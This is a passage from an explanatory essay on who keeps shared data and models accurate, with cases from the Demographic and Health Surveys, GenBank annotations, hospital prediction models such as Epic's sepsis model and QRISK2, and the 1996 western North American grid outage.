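A missed survey is harder to make up for than a neglected software flaw, which an analyst can still describe correctly a year later. The Demographic and Health Surveys send interviewers to households in low- and middle-income countries to ask about births, deaths and health and, in many surveys, to measure children and test blood. In some countries, no other survey represents the whole population. Brookings' *An ode to the Demographic and Health Survey program* (2025) gives examples of what governments learn from the surveys, such as the 22-percentage-point fall in the share of Kenyan children with stunted growth between 1993 and 2022.

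The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had funded the Demographic and Health Surveys programme since 1984, supporting more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries. The US government ended it on 24 February 2025, according to *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025), the Population Reference Bureau's report on a meeting it organised. Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* puts the cancelled contract with the company ICF at $236.8 million for 2024 to 2029, and says that more than two dozen surveys were under way.

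Everyone involved noticed at once, and researchers, statisticians and donors began separate efforts to preserve the existing data, finish nearly complete surveys and find money for later ones.

The existing data survived, but distribution failed for months. King explains in *Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) Data Again Available to New Users* that new researchers could not apply for access and existing users could not obtain data for additional countries. A researcher with the Kenyan files could keep working on Kenya but could not add Uganda for comparison. IPUMS, a data project at the University of Minnesota, offers a version of the surveys that makes countries and years easier to compare. The restriction applied to that version too, so newcomers could not get the data there either.

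In July 2025 the Gates Foundation committed $39 million over three years and became the largest donor. Its grant pays for the website and free access to the data, and helps complete some surveys. Registration has since reopened. The DHS Program reports that other donors and host countries are paying to finish selected surveys. The Gates grant comes to about $13 million a year, compared with roughly $47 million for the cancelled contract. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* describes a May 2026 meeting where specialists reported that the programme was continuing but still had funding gaps.

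The interrupted surveys were a failure to make the fix, which here means replacing old figures with new ones. *USAID funding cuts have disrupted crucial Demographic and Health Surveys* (bne IntelliNews, 2025), citing the research site Our World in Data, reports disrupted surveys in 23 countries. A later survey can recover some of what a delayed one would have recorded, because interviewers ask women about all the children they have had. A mother interviewed in 2028 can report a child who died in 2025. But a country that didn't weigh children or test them for anaemia in 2025 can't recover those measurements later.

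The delay also leaves governments using older data. Suppose a ministry uses a 2020 survey to decide where to build clinics, and the survey due in 2025 is delayed until 2027. For two extra years, the ministry will send money to the districts that needed it most in 2020. Some countries have another source, because UNICEF, the UN children's agency, runs household surveys on many of the same topics. Countries that paid for more of their own surveys would depend less on foreign donors, but the poorest would find this hardest. The Gates grant lasts until about mid-2028, when the surveys will need new funding.

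### Who may correct a gene record?

Even a well-funded steward may lack the right to correct the data, or may choose not to use that right. GenBank is a public archive of genetic sequences at the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), part of the US National Institutes of Health. Researchers who submit a sequence also supply its annotation, which names the species it came from and may describe what its genes do, and they keep control of the record. Anyone can report a mistake to NCBI, but a correction normally needs the submitter's agreement, and the submitter may have left research years ago.

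NCBI also maintains RefSeq, a collection of reference sequences drawn largely from GenBank. NCBI acts as an archivist for GenBank, but it controls the RefSeq records and can edit them without asking the original submitter.

In 2008 more than 250 scientists who study fungi asked in a letter to *Science* for the right to add corrections to other people's GenBank records. *Taxonomic Reliability of DNA Sequences in Public Sequence Databases* (Nilsson et al., 2006) had estimated that about 20% of the fungal sequences it examined might have the wrong species name. David Lipman, then NCBI's director, opposed the idea because changing researchers' records would conflict with GenBank's purpose as an archive. Published papers cite these records, so readers need to be able to see what the researchers submitted, and corrections from outsiders can also be wrong.

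Error rates depend heavily on what the annotation describes, and it is easier to identify an animal than to establish which chemical reaction an enzyme assists. Alexandra Schnoes, Patricia Babbitt and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, checked the stated functions of proteins from 37 well-studied enzyme families. In the large protein collection that includes translated GenBank sequences, and in two other databases, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the six broader groups that contained these families. In Swiss-Prot, whose curators check entries by hand, the rate was close to zero for most families. Usually the mistake was to claim a more specific function than the evidence supported. Matthieu Leray and colleagues (2019), in *GenBank is a reliable resource for 21st century biodiversity research*, checked animal identifications and estimated that fewer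 than 1% of the mitochondrial sequences they examined had the wrong genus, the level above species.

Wrong annotations spread because researchers rarely test the function of a new gene in a laboratory. Instead, a program finds the most similar gene in the databases and copies its description. Suppose each copy of a correct description has a 95% chance of being right, and copies of wrong descriptions are always wrong. After five rounds of copying, 77% of descriptions would still be right, and after ten rounds, 60%. Correcting the first record does not correct the copies, much as repairing an AI model does not repair the models that others have trained from it. Schnoes and colleagues found that the error rate in the large protein collection rose between 1993 and 2005.

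RefSeq's editors have the right to correct errors, but they must find them first. Florian Breitwieser and colleagues (2019), in *Human contamination in bacterial genomes has created thousands of spurious proteins*, found pieces of human DNA in 2,250 RefSeq genomes of bacteria and other single-celled organisms. Annotation programs had mistaken some of these pieces for genes, and 3,437 of the resulting spurious proteins had spread into two widely used databases. Martin Steinegger and Steven Salzberg (2020), in *Terminating contamination*, searched more widely and found more than two million contaminated sequences in GenBank and about 114,000 in RefSeq. GenBank is much larger, so these counts alone don't show how the two error rates compare. NCBI can act on findings like these, so both studies may overstate the errors that remain.

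In GenBank, deciding and fixing are the tasks most likely to fail, because outsiders can notice and report an error but cannot correct it. Requiring users to report errors would achieve little as long as submitters could ignore the reports. In RefSeq, noticing was the weak point. In both databases, corrections often fail to reach annotations that other people have already copied.

A database can correct a record and still preserve the original. A botanist who disagrees with the name on a dried plant in a museum adds a dated label and leaves the old one in place. GenBank could similarly display signed corrections beside the submitter's annotation, although someone would have to judge disputes between experts. The programs that copy descriptions from one gene to the next would also need to read the corrections.

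## Who notices when a prediction model used in many hospitals stops working?

Judging whether a prediction model still works takes the outcomes of many patients. If a model gives one patient a 12% chance of dying and that patient dies, the model may still have been right. Each hospital knows what happened to its own patients, but it may have few relevant cases, and it usually can't retrain a model it bought. The supplier can retrain the model but often doesn't learn what happened to the patients.

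### How long does one hospital need?

Suppose a hospital has 20 sepsis patients a month and uses a model to warn staff when a patient is developing sepsis. The model used to flag 60% of these patients in time, but after a change in the hospital's records it flags only 50%. That is about ten patients a month instead of twelve, a difference that could easily be chance in a single month.

The hospital can wait until it has more cases. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one, the number of sepsis cases it needs is roughly

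n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

The constants 1.645 (for the 5%) and 0.842 (for the 80%) come from the normal distribution. The figures in the last column of the table apply if ten hospitals of the same size all have the fault and combine their cases.

| Sensitivity falls from 60% to | Sepsis cases needed | One hospital | Ten hospitals together |
|---|---|---|---|
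| 55% | 600 | 2½ years | 3 months |
| 50% | 151 | 7½ months | 3 weeks |
| 40% | 38 | 2 months | 6 days |

Pooling also reduces the number of patients the model misses before the hospitals detect the fall. After a fall to 50%, the model misses about 15 extra patients during the 151 cases that the ten hospitals need between them. If each hospital waited for 151 cases of its own, the model would miss about 150 extra patients across the ten.

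These times are optimistic, because a hospital that repeats the test every month will eventually get a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is reduced to 1% per test, detecting a fall to 50% takes 244 cases instead of 151. One hospital would need a year to collect that many, and ten hospitals would need about five weeks. If only one of the ten has the fault, pooling the results hides it, as it hid the rarer infection at three of the forty hospitals. The group would need more than six years to detect the fault from the combined results, so it also has to compare the hospitals with one another.

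Large hospitals can detect a decline sooner. MetroHealth, a big public hospital in Cleveland, had 1,850 sepsis cases in just over a year, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, the hospital could detect a fall from 60% to 50% by itself in about a month.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which makes medical record software for many American hospitals, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They reviewed 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 to check whether the model had raised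 an alert before sepsis set in.

Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 67% of these cases. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It scored 0.63 for ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83.

Epic disputed the findings, arguing that the researchers had not first tuned the model to the hospital, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong but objected to its definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis but is a poor guide to when it began, which matters because a warning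 is useful only if it comes early. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who already suspected an infection could raise the score by ordering antibiotics.

The model may never have worked well at Michigan, so the test there doesn't show that it had stopped working. By the time the results came out, hospitals had been using the model for up to three years. Later tests gave widely varying results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught only 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero.

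Nurses at Michigan noticed another problem much faster. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, they complained of too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that daily alerts across the hospitals rose by 43% early in the pandemic, although patient numbers fell by 35%. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but a busy ward can struggle even with those. Staff notice too many alerts the same day because the alerts interrupt their work, which a missing alert doesn't do. The hospital could also act alone, because switching off an alert doesn't require access to the model.

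Epic released a second version in November 2022. Epic trained it to predict a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it further on their own past patients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems that had all done this local training. The old version kept calculating scores in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. Version 2 scored between 0.82 and 0.92 for how well it ranked patients, and version 1 between 0.65 and 0.84. To compare the sites, the researchers calculated the alert threshold each would need to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

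| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to rank patients | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, probably far fewer. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who already had sepsis by then (last row). If we count those patients as missed, the share caught at Michigan falls from 60% to 42%.

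The true share may be even lower. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so they missed patients whose infections everyone overlooked. Alerts may also have prompted some of those orders, which would make the model look more accurate. Other recent results are similar, though. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, version 2 caught 62% of sepsis cases, with six false alerts for every true one.

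By August 2025, nearly three years after the release, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Epic figures that Wong and colleagues report. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1, even though version 2 was the better model.

### A sound formula with the wrong inputs

Outsiders questioned the Epic model itself, but in Britain in 2016, the software around a sound heart-risk formula fed it the wrong information. The formula, QRISK2, estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and family doctors use it to decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. ClinRisk supplied the calculator, and another company, TPP, built it into SystmOne, its record system for GP practices.

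SystmOne could fill in the calculator from a patient's record. The two used different codes for diagnoses, so TPP needed a table to match them. TPP said that some codes were missing before it added the calculator and that the matching introduced further errors (Digital Health, *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected*, 2016). For example, if a diagnosis that raises the risk had no match, the calculator would score the patient as if they didn't have it.

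TPP estimated that the errors affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. The errors went back as far as 2009. Geddes wrote in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to practices, that TPP identified them in April 2016. But Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported GP leaders as saying that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before that.

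TPP reported the problem to the Health and Social Care Information Centre, which ran national IT services for the NHS. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, learned of it on 26 April and wrote to practices on 11 May, according to Management in Practice. TPP had sent GPs lists of patients on 29 April, but the calculator stayed available for about two more weeks, until the MHRA directed the company to disable it. The company had fixed the fault by 9 June, and the MHRA (2016) judged the overall risk to patients low.

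After the repair, TPP recalculated the scores and sorted patients into four groups for review. GPs had to review the records, starting with patients who weren't taking statins and whose score had risen from below 20% to above it. They also had to tell patients whose scores had been significantly wrong. Some patients had moved to practices with other record systems, so the Information Centre had to trace them and send the old and new scores to their new doctors. On average the two scores differed little, but a small error could still matter to someone close to the threshold for treatment.

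Nobody could now work out the correct untreated score for patients who had started statins because of an inflated one. The drug had since lowered their cholesterol, so a new score below 10% might reflect the treatment. Geddes's letter included advice to tell these patients that their correct untreated score was unknown and let them choose between staying on the drug and trying without it.

Monitoring outcomes would have been too slow to find this fault, because the ten-year predictions from 2009 could not be fully checked until 2019. GPs who cleared the form and typed in the details themselves got correct scores, as did anyone who used the public QRISK2 website. Testing a few invented patients after each software change, once with the automatically filled form and once with the details typed by hand, could therefore have exposed the errors in an afternoon, provided that those patients had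 the mismatched diagnoses. The same test would not have found the missing admissions in the forty-hospital example, because the software was correctly reading records that were wrong.

### How many hospitals check

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, with data from 2,425 hospitals according to the University of Minnesota. Of these hospitals, 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from the company that supplied their record system. Only 61% of the hospitals using models had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested for bias. About a quarter of all the hospitals were therefore using models without having checked their accuracy locally.

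Hospitals were more likely to run these tests if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had developed models themselves. These advantages often go together, so it is hard to separate the effect of money from the effect of having staff who understand models. Poorer hospitals may face a second disadvantage, because many are also small and have few cases to test a model on. Teaching their staff to test models would help them find large faults, but they would need other hospitals' cases to find smaller ones.

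*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025), from the federal government's health IT office (ASTP), reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use it. Most hospitals using it reported some evaluation or monitoring after they had put a model into service, but fewer did this for all or most of their models, so a hospital may check its sepsis model but not the one that predicts missed appointments.

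Three-quarters of hospitals said that several bodies shared accountability for evaluating predictive AI. A committee might sensibly set the rules while each department checks its own models, or each body might assume that another is checking. Surveys of this kind can't show which is happening, and hospitals may overstate their own diligence.

### Pooling what hospitals see

The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, for tools that interpret medical images. Sites send in the tool's findings, details of the scan and the radiologist's report, and can compare their results with other sites' results. Suppose a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain agrees with radiologists on 95% of scans, but agreement falls to 85% at only one hospital, in the month that hospital installs a new scanner. The hospital should check the scanner. The supplier should check its software if agreement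 falls at every site in the week of an update.

Monitoring is easier in radiology because a specialist normally reads every scan within hours or days. A readmission model's predictions can't be checked for a month, or QRISK2's for ten years. But a tool that agrees with the radiologist isn't necessarily accurate. Radiologists who see the tool's result before they write the report may be swayed by it, and the registry can't count a bleed that both the tool and the radiologist missed.

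In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits thousands of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, published guidance on the use of AI. They ask hospitals to test tools before using them, to keep monitoring them afterwards and to settle in the contract what the supplier will do. They also encourage hospitals to report AI safety problems confidentially to independent organisations that collect such reports, so that a hospital with a few puzzling cases could learn that others had seen the same thing. The guidance is voluntary, and a small hospital may not have anybody to carry it out.

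There is more evidence that pooling information across hospitals helps people notice faults than that it helps patients. Wong and colleagues had each of their four sites analyse its own data and combined only the results, so no patient records had to leave a hospital. No site could have discovered by itself that the same model needed a threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another. Subasri and colleagues found that retraining a model when their monitoring detected a shift improved its predictions during the pandemic, but they tested this on past data from Toronto hospitals. A stronger test would compare how soon hospitals inside and outside a registry find the same fault, and what happens to their patients.

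### What suppliers must disclose

A hospital can monitor a model more easily if it knows how well the supplier expects the model to perform and which patients the supplier tested it on. Since January 2025, federal rules have required suppliers to provide such facts for predictive tools that come with certified record software, which hospitals need for some Medicare programmes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the list of 31 items, known as a model card. The items include who paid for the tool, its training data, its known limits, its validation results, and how the supplier will maintain and monitor it. Suppliers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

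Both duties end on 28 December 2026, when most of a new rule called HTI-5 takes effect (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). ONC, the federal office that certifies record software, issued the rule in October. It had proposed dropping 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026) but dropped only 14 (Vaidya, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, 2026). It still ended the requirement for model cards. It also ended suppliers' duty to keep reviewing and updating the cards and their risk management (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026).

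ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the work of producing them discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. Most public comments on the cards opposed removing them, including one from the California Attorney General (2026). Some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly for the people who choose and oversee a hospital's software.

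The commenters have the better argument on that point. A nurse on shift has no reason to read about training data, but a committee deciding whether to buy a sepsis model does. If the committee had known in 2018 that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, it could have asked how early the warnings came. But a card can't show what happens at a particular hospital after the sale. An accurate card for QRISK2 would have described a good formula, but the scores in SystmOne would still have been wrong.

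From 28 December, hospitals that want this information will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 items into their contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large health system can probably insist on this, but a rural hospital has much less leverage. *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Epic has promised to keep providing its documentation voluntarily. So many hospitals use models from their record supplier that a few such promises could cover much of the market, but a supplier can withdraw a voluntary promise more easily than it can stop complying with a rule.

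### Updates approved in advance

The FDA regulates some prediction models as medical devices, and a supplier normally needs the agency's permission before making a significant change to one. This is a problem for models that need regular retraining, so in 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The agency published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

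A plan has to describe the intended changes, explain how the supplier will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the supplier of a tool that finds lung nodules might plan to retrain it twice a year on images from new scanners. The plan might allow a release only if the new version finds at least 92% of the nodules in a fixed set of test images, with no more false alarms than before. The supplier would not have to apply again before releasing a version that passed, but it would need a new review if it wanted the tool to look for broken ribs as well.

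Many models in hospital record systems never go through this process. Some software that supports doctors' decisions falls outside the legal definition of a device. In January 2026 the FDA also relaxed its enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) judged that this was not a fundamental change of approach. The supplier of an unregulated model can retrain it at any time without first showing anyone how it will test the result.

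A plan also depends on which patients the test set includes. Suppose the supplier retrains the nodule tool, and it now finds 94% of the nodules in the test images, up from 92%. At a hospital with an old scanner that the test set doesn't cover, the tool now finds 80% of nodules, down from 90%. The supplier has followed its plan and can release the update. Only that hospital has the scans that would show the drop.

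## Who keeps a jointly built model or digital twin matched to the real system?

A hospital can test a prediction model on its own patients, but no power company can test a grid model by itself, because the model has to predict how equipment belonging to many companies will behave together. Only a large disturbance tests much of the model at once. One such disturbance, on 10 August 1996, showed that the shared model of the western North American grid was badly wrong.

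The western grid joins the western United States to British Columbia, Alberta and a small part of Mexico. In 1996 its utilities worked together through a voluntary association, the Western Systems Coordinating Council. Each utility supplied data on its own equipment for a shared model, which planners used to decide how much power the main lines could safely carry.

### The outage of 10 August 1996

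On a hot Saturday, the Northwest and Canada were sending a great deal of power south to California. Two large lines were already out of service. At 15:42 a third, carrying 1,300 MW, sagged close to a tree, short-circuited and switched off. Its power moved to other lines, and voltages along the lower Columbia River fell. Five minutes later, faulty protective equipment began switching off thirteen generators at the McNary dam, one after another. Power began to surge back and forth between north and south, and the surges grew until the main lines to California disconnected, 75 seconds after the first McNary generator stopped. The grid then broke into four parts, cutting off 30,390 MW of demand and 7.49 million customers.

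These figures come from *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999). The three engineers worked for the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the transmission network in the Northwest. When they replayed the outage in the shared model, the simulated grid's oscillations died out and its voltages did not fall. The drop in frequency after the McNary failure was only 60% of the real one.

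The most dangerous error concerned damping, which measures how quickly a swing dies away. If you push a child on a swing once, friction makes each swing smaller than the last, so the damping is positive. If you push at the right moment every time, the swings grow, and the damping is negative. For a damping ratio ζ, the size of each swing is the size of the one before multiplied by

e^(−2πζ/√(1 − ζ²)).

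At 10% damping, each swing is about half as large as the last, and at zero the swings stay the same size. In the recordings from 10 August, damping was about zero at first, then −2.66%, which makes each swing 18% larger than the last, and then −7.62%, which makes each swing 62% larger. One full swing took four to five seconds.

### Five corrections

Kosterev and colleagues changed the model in five places before it reproduced the outage.

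| Part of the grid | In the shared model | On 10 August |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current line from Oregon to Los Angeles | Two terminals with very simple controls | Four terminals, with controls that let its power oscillate |
| Automatic balancing of supply and demand | Absent | Three dams raised their output to replace McNary, which loaded the lines further |
| Large steam power stations | Raised output as soon as frequency fell | Could take minutes to respond |
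| Power stations on the lower Columbia | Lacked some voltage controls | Controls and limits reduced their support for the voltage |
| Customers' demand | Followed one simple rule | Included many motors, in air conditioners and irrigation pumps |

The corrected model came close to the recordings. The doubling times in this table follow from the damping and the speed of the swings.

| Stage | Recorded damping | Simulated damping | Swings doubled in size every (recorded) | Swings doubled in size every (simulated) |
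|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the oscillations | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| After the dams raised output | −2.66% | −2.62% | 17 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Just before the break-up | −7.62% | −6.35% | 7 seconds | 8 seconds |

Even if every utility had described its equipment perfectly, the shared model could still have missed the outage. Simulations of this kind usually left out automatic balancing, and nobody was responsible for modelling the mix of air conditioners and pumps running that afternoon. Someone therefore had to compare the complete model with the grid as a whole.

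### A good fit can have the wrong explanation

*Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* (Hauer and Dagle, 1999) reports that engineers at another firm, Powertech Labs, matched the same recordings about as well with different corrections. Powertech kept a simple description of demand and concluded that the direct-current line had hardly affected the oscillations. The Bonneville engineers had relied partly on small differences in timing between signals, but their recording equipment could delay one channel relative to the next by up to half a second, which was nearly enough to produce those differences.

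The disagreement affected which companies should do the repairs. Bonneville's analysis pointed to the controls of the direct-current line, among other things. Powertech's analysis suggested that adjusting the stabilisers (devices that damp swings) on a few large generators in the Southwest or Canada could have prevented the oscillations.

One disturbance often can't settle a dispute over which part of a shared model is wrong. Suppose simulated damping is six percentage points too high. Engineers could correct it by adjusting the model of the direct-current line to remove four points and the model of customers' motors to remove two, or by removing all six through the motor model. A second disturbance on a cool night, with few motors running, could show which correction was right. Hauer and Dagle recommend checking a model against many disturbances, deliberate tests and the grid's everyday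 behaviour. They describe a 1977 test that western engineers first matched with physically unrealistic values for some generator parts, then matched equally well with realistic ones.

### The warnings before the outage

The council had known for years that its model might be wrong. In 1988 it set up a group of specialists to investigate doubts about how the model handled oscillations. In 1990 the group recommended installing recorders around the grid and comparing the model with the grid's behaviour under stress, and the council's technical committee agreed. The specialists later found that swings between Canada and California sometimes had much less damping than the model predicted. But most planners worried about a faster kind of swing, whose danger the model exaggerated.

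The model's errors had therefore been noticed and reported, but decisions and repairs came slowly. The council depended on experts lent by its members, and the utilities were cutting these staff as they prepared for a more competitive market. According to Hauer and Dagle, none of the council's permanent staff attended any of the specialists' meetings in six years. Hauer had been deeply involved in this work and was judging how the council had treated his own side's warnings. But the Bonneville engineers' failed replay supports his main point, because the standard model showed ample damping where the recordings showed none.

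There were also signs on the day. Damping was 8.4% that morning, fell to 3.7% after a line failed in the early afternoon, and was 3.5% after the line near the tree failed at 15:42. Western engineers regarded anything below 4% as dangerous. Hauer and Dagle estimate that better tools could have given operators about six minutes' warning. Prototypes existed, but nobody had installed them in the control room.

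### How the west repaired its model

After the outage, operators cut the limit on the main alternating-current lines between Oregon and California from 4,800 to 3,200 MW, and the limit on the direct-current line from 3,100 to 2,000 MW. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the continent's grids, says in *Power System Model Validation* (2010) that successfully validating the model was one of the main conditions for restoring the old limits.

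The lower limits gave the companies a strong reason to repair the model. If each megawatt-hour sent south earned a profit of $10, the lost 2,700 MW would cost sellers $27,000 for every hour the lines would otherwise have been full. Even so, the engineers needed nearly a year to reconstruct the state of the grid just before the outage, and another six months to make the simulation match.

The council also required owners to test every generator larger than 10 MW. Engineers who visited the power stations found that some models described the wrong type of equipment and others included stabilisers that were out of service. The engineers could also repair or adjust badly tuned controls while they were there.

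Owners had to repeat the tests every five years, but a model that passed could still be wrong. Bonneville compared owners' models with recordings of real disturbances and found that 60% to 70% did not accurately predict how the power station had behaved (Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues, 2014, *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data*). A planned test covers only some of the conditions a power station may face, and two firms testing the same power station can get materially different results.

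Bonneville had begun in 1999 to install phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current many times a second with precise time stamps. When something goes wrong near a power station fitted with one, the recording serves as a test at no extra cost. In 2006 the council's successor, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), officially accepted these recordings for validating models. The owner of a nuclear power station in Washington State avoided shutting it down for a test, which Bonneville estimated would have cost between $100,000 and $700,000 in lost revenue. Silverstein and colleagues, some of whom ran these programmes, present their paper as a success story, but they also report how many models failed.

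A mismatch can come from a fault in the real system rather than in the model. In 2009 the generators at the Grand Coulee dam reacted to an oscillation differently from what their model predicted. Bonneville's engineers suspected that a stabiliser had stopped working, and the dam's operator confirmed it. Changing the model to fit the recorded response would have hidden the fault.

Operators in the west also tested the whole grid in May 2001 by turning off automatic balancing everywhere and deliberately dropping generation at the Grand Coulee and Hoover dams. Many fuel-burning power stations did not respond to the fall in frequency, which matched what Kosterev and colleagues had assumed when they corrected the model. By 2014 a WECC working group was comparing the model with every major disturbance. When Arizona lost 1,700 MW of generation in July 2012, the simulation did not match the recordings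 well until engineers revised the data on how power stations respond to frequency.

It is hard to say how much safer this made the grid. *Thirty Years after 1996* (Trudnowski, 2026) credits the outage with better monitoring, modelling and testing. But it notes that damping problems began to subside in about 2015 because solar power in southern California changed the flows on the lines from the north. Damping might therefore have improved even with a poor model.

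### Who must supply, check and compare

In August 2003 a blackout affected 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. As before, investigators spent thousands of hours reconstructing the state of the grid and recommended regular checks of models against real events. Congress made reliability standards enforceable in 2005. NERC writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. In 2014 FERC approved standards that divide the upkeep of grid models into three duties.

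| Standard | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| MOD-032 | Supply data for the shared model | Owners of power stations and lines, and some others; regional planning bodies say what they need |
| MOD-026 and MOD-027 | Check the model of each power station | The owner |
| MOD-033 | Compare the model of a region with what really happened | The regional planning body, using recordings from grid operators |

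NERC's 2010 paper had described the gap that MOD-033 was meant to fill. Engineers regularly checked models of individual power stations, but not models of whole grids. NERC also found that some accurate models never reached the shared one. An owner applying for a connection might give the local utility a detailed model under an agreement that barred the utility from passing it on. Wind turbine manufacturers were especially reluctant to share their models. NERC recommended that nobody connect a device to the grid unless planners could model it.

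### Solar and wind plants that behaved unexpectedly

Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines feed the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose software controls how they respond to a disturbance. On 4 June 2022, a brief fault near Odessa, Texas, led solar plants to cut their output by about 1,700 MW. Inverter software can trigger an unnecessary disconnection when voltage dips briefly, and plants with similar software may all disconnect at once.

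NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry: Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) counts ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants unexpectedly cut output, by nearly 15,000 MW in total. About two-thirds of that reduction came between 2020 and 2024. Planning studies had not predicted the events, and NERC could not reproduce them afterwards. The shared models had failed in much the same way as the western model in 1996, though owners now had a legal duty to supply data.

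In June 2024 NERC asked owners for basic facts about their plants, such as the settings that make an inverter disconnect. So few replied that it had to extend the deadline. Many owners did not have the information and had to ask a manufacturer or consultant. For 150 plants, NERC then compared the settings that owners reported from the plant itself, the owners' model files, and the shared model of the whole grid. The table shows how often the values matched.

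| Setting | Plant and owner's file | Owner's file and shared model | Plant and shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to changes in frequency | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| How strongly it cuts output when frequency is high | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| How strongly it raises output when frequency is low | 41% | 70% | 46% |
| How far frequency must fall before it responds | 42% | 68% | 35% |

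Except for the simple on-off setting, the values in the owner's file often differed from those at the plant before the data left the company. For one setting, the shared model was slightly closer to the plant than the owner's file was. Some mismatches may be mistakes on NERC's form, since owners typed in the plant settings themselves. But an owner that gets its settings wrong on NERC's form would probably get them wrong for a planner too.

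### Why a duty to submit data was not enough

A plant owner could meet its duty to supply data by submitting a complete file with the wrong numbers. The people who knew the right numbers often worked for the inverter's manufacturer, which the standards did not cover. *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, from MRO, the reliability body for much of central North America, attributes many of the modelling problems to "a lack of ownership, accountability, and technical rigor". Each plant has a legal owner, but that owner may never have needed to understand the software.

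A model that was accurate when the plant opened can also become wrong without anyone changing it. NERC warns that updating an inverter's software can reset its settings to the factory defaults. Suppose a plant is set to wait two seconds before disconnecting when the voltage is low, and the factory default is a tenth of a second. After the update, the plant may disconnect during a disturbance that the model predicts it will survive. On an ordinary day the plant still produces as much power as before, so its output doesn't reveal the mismatch.

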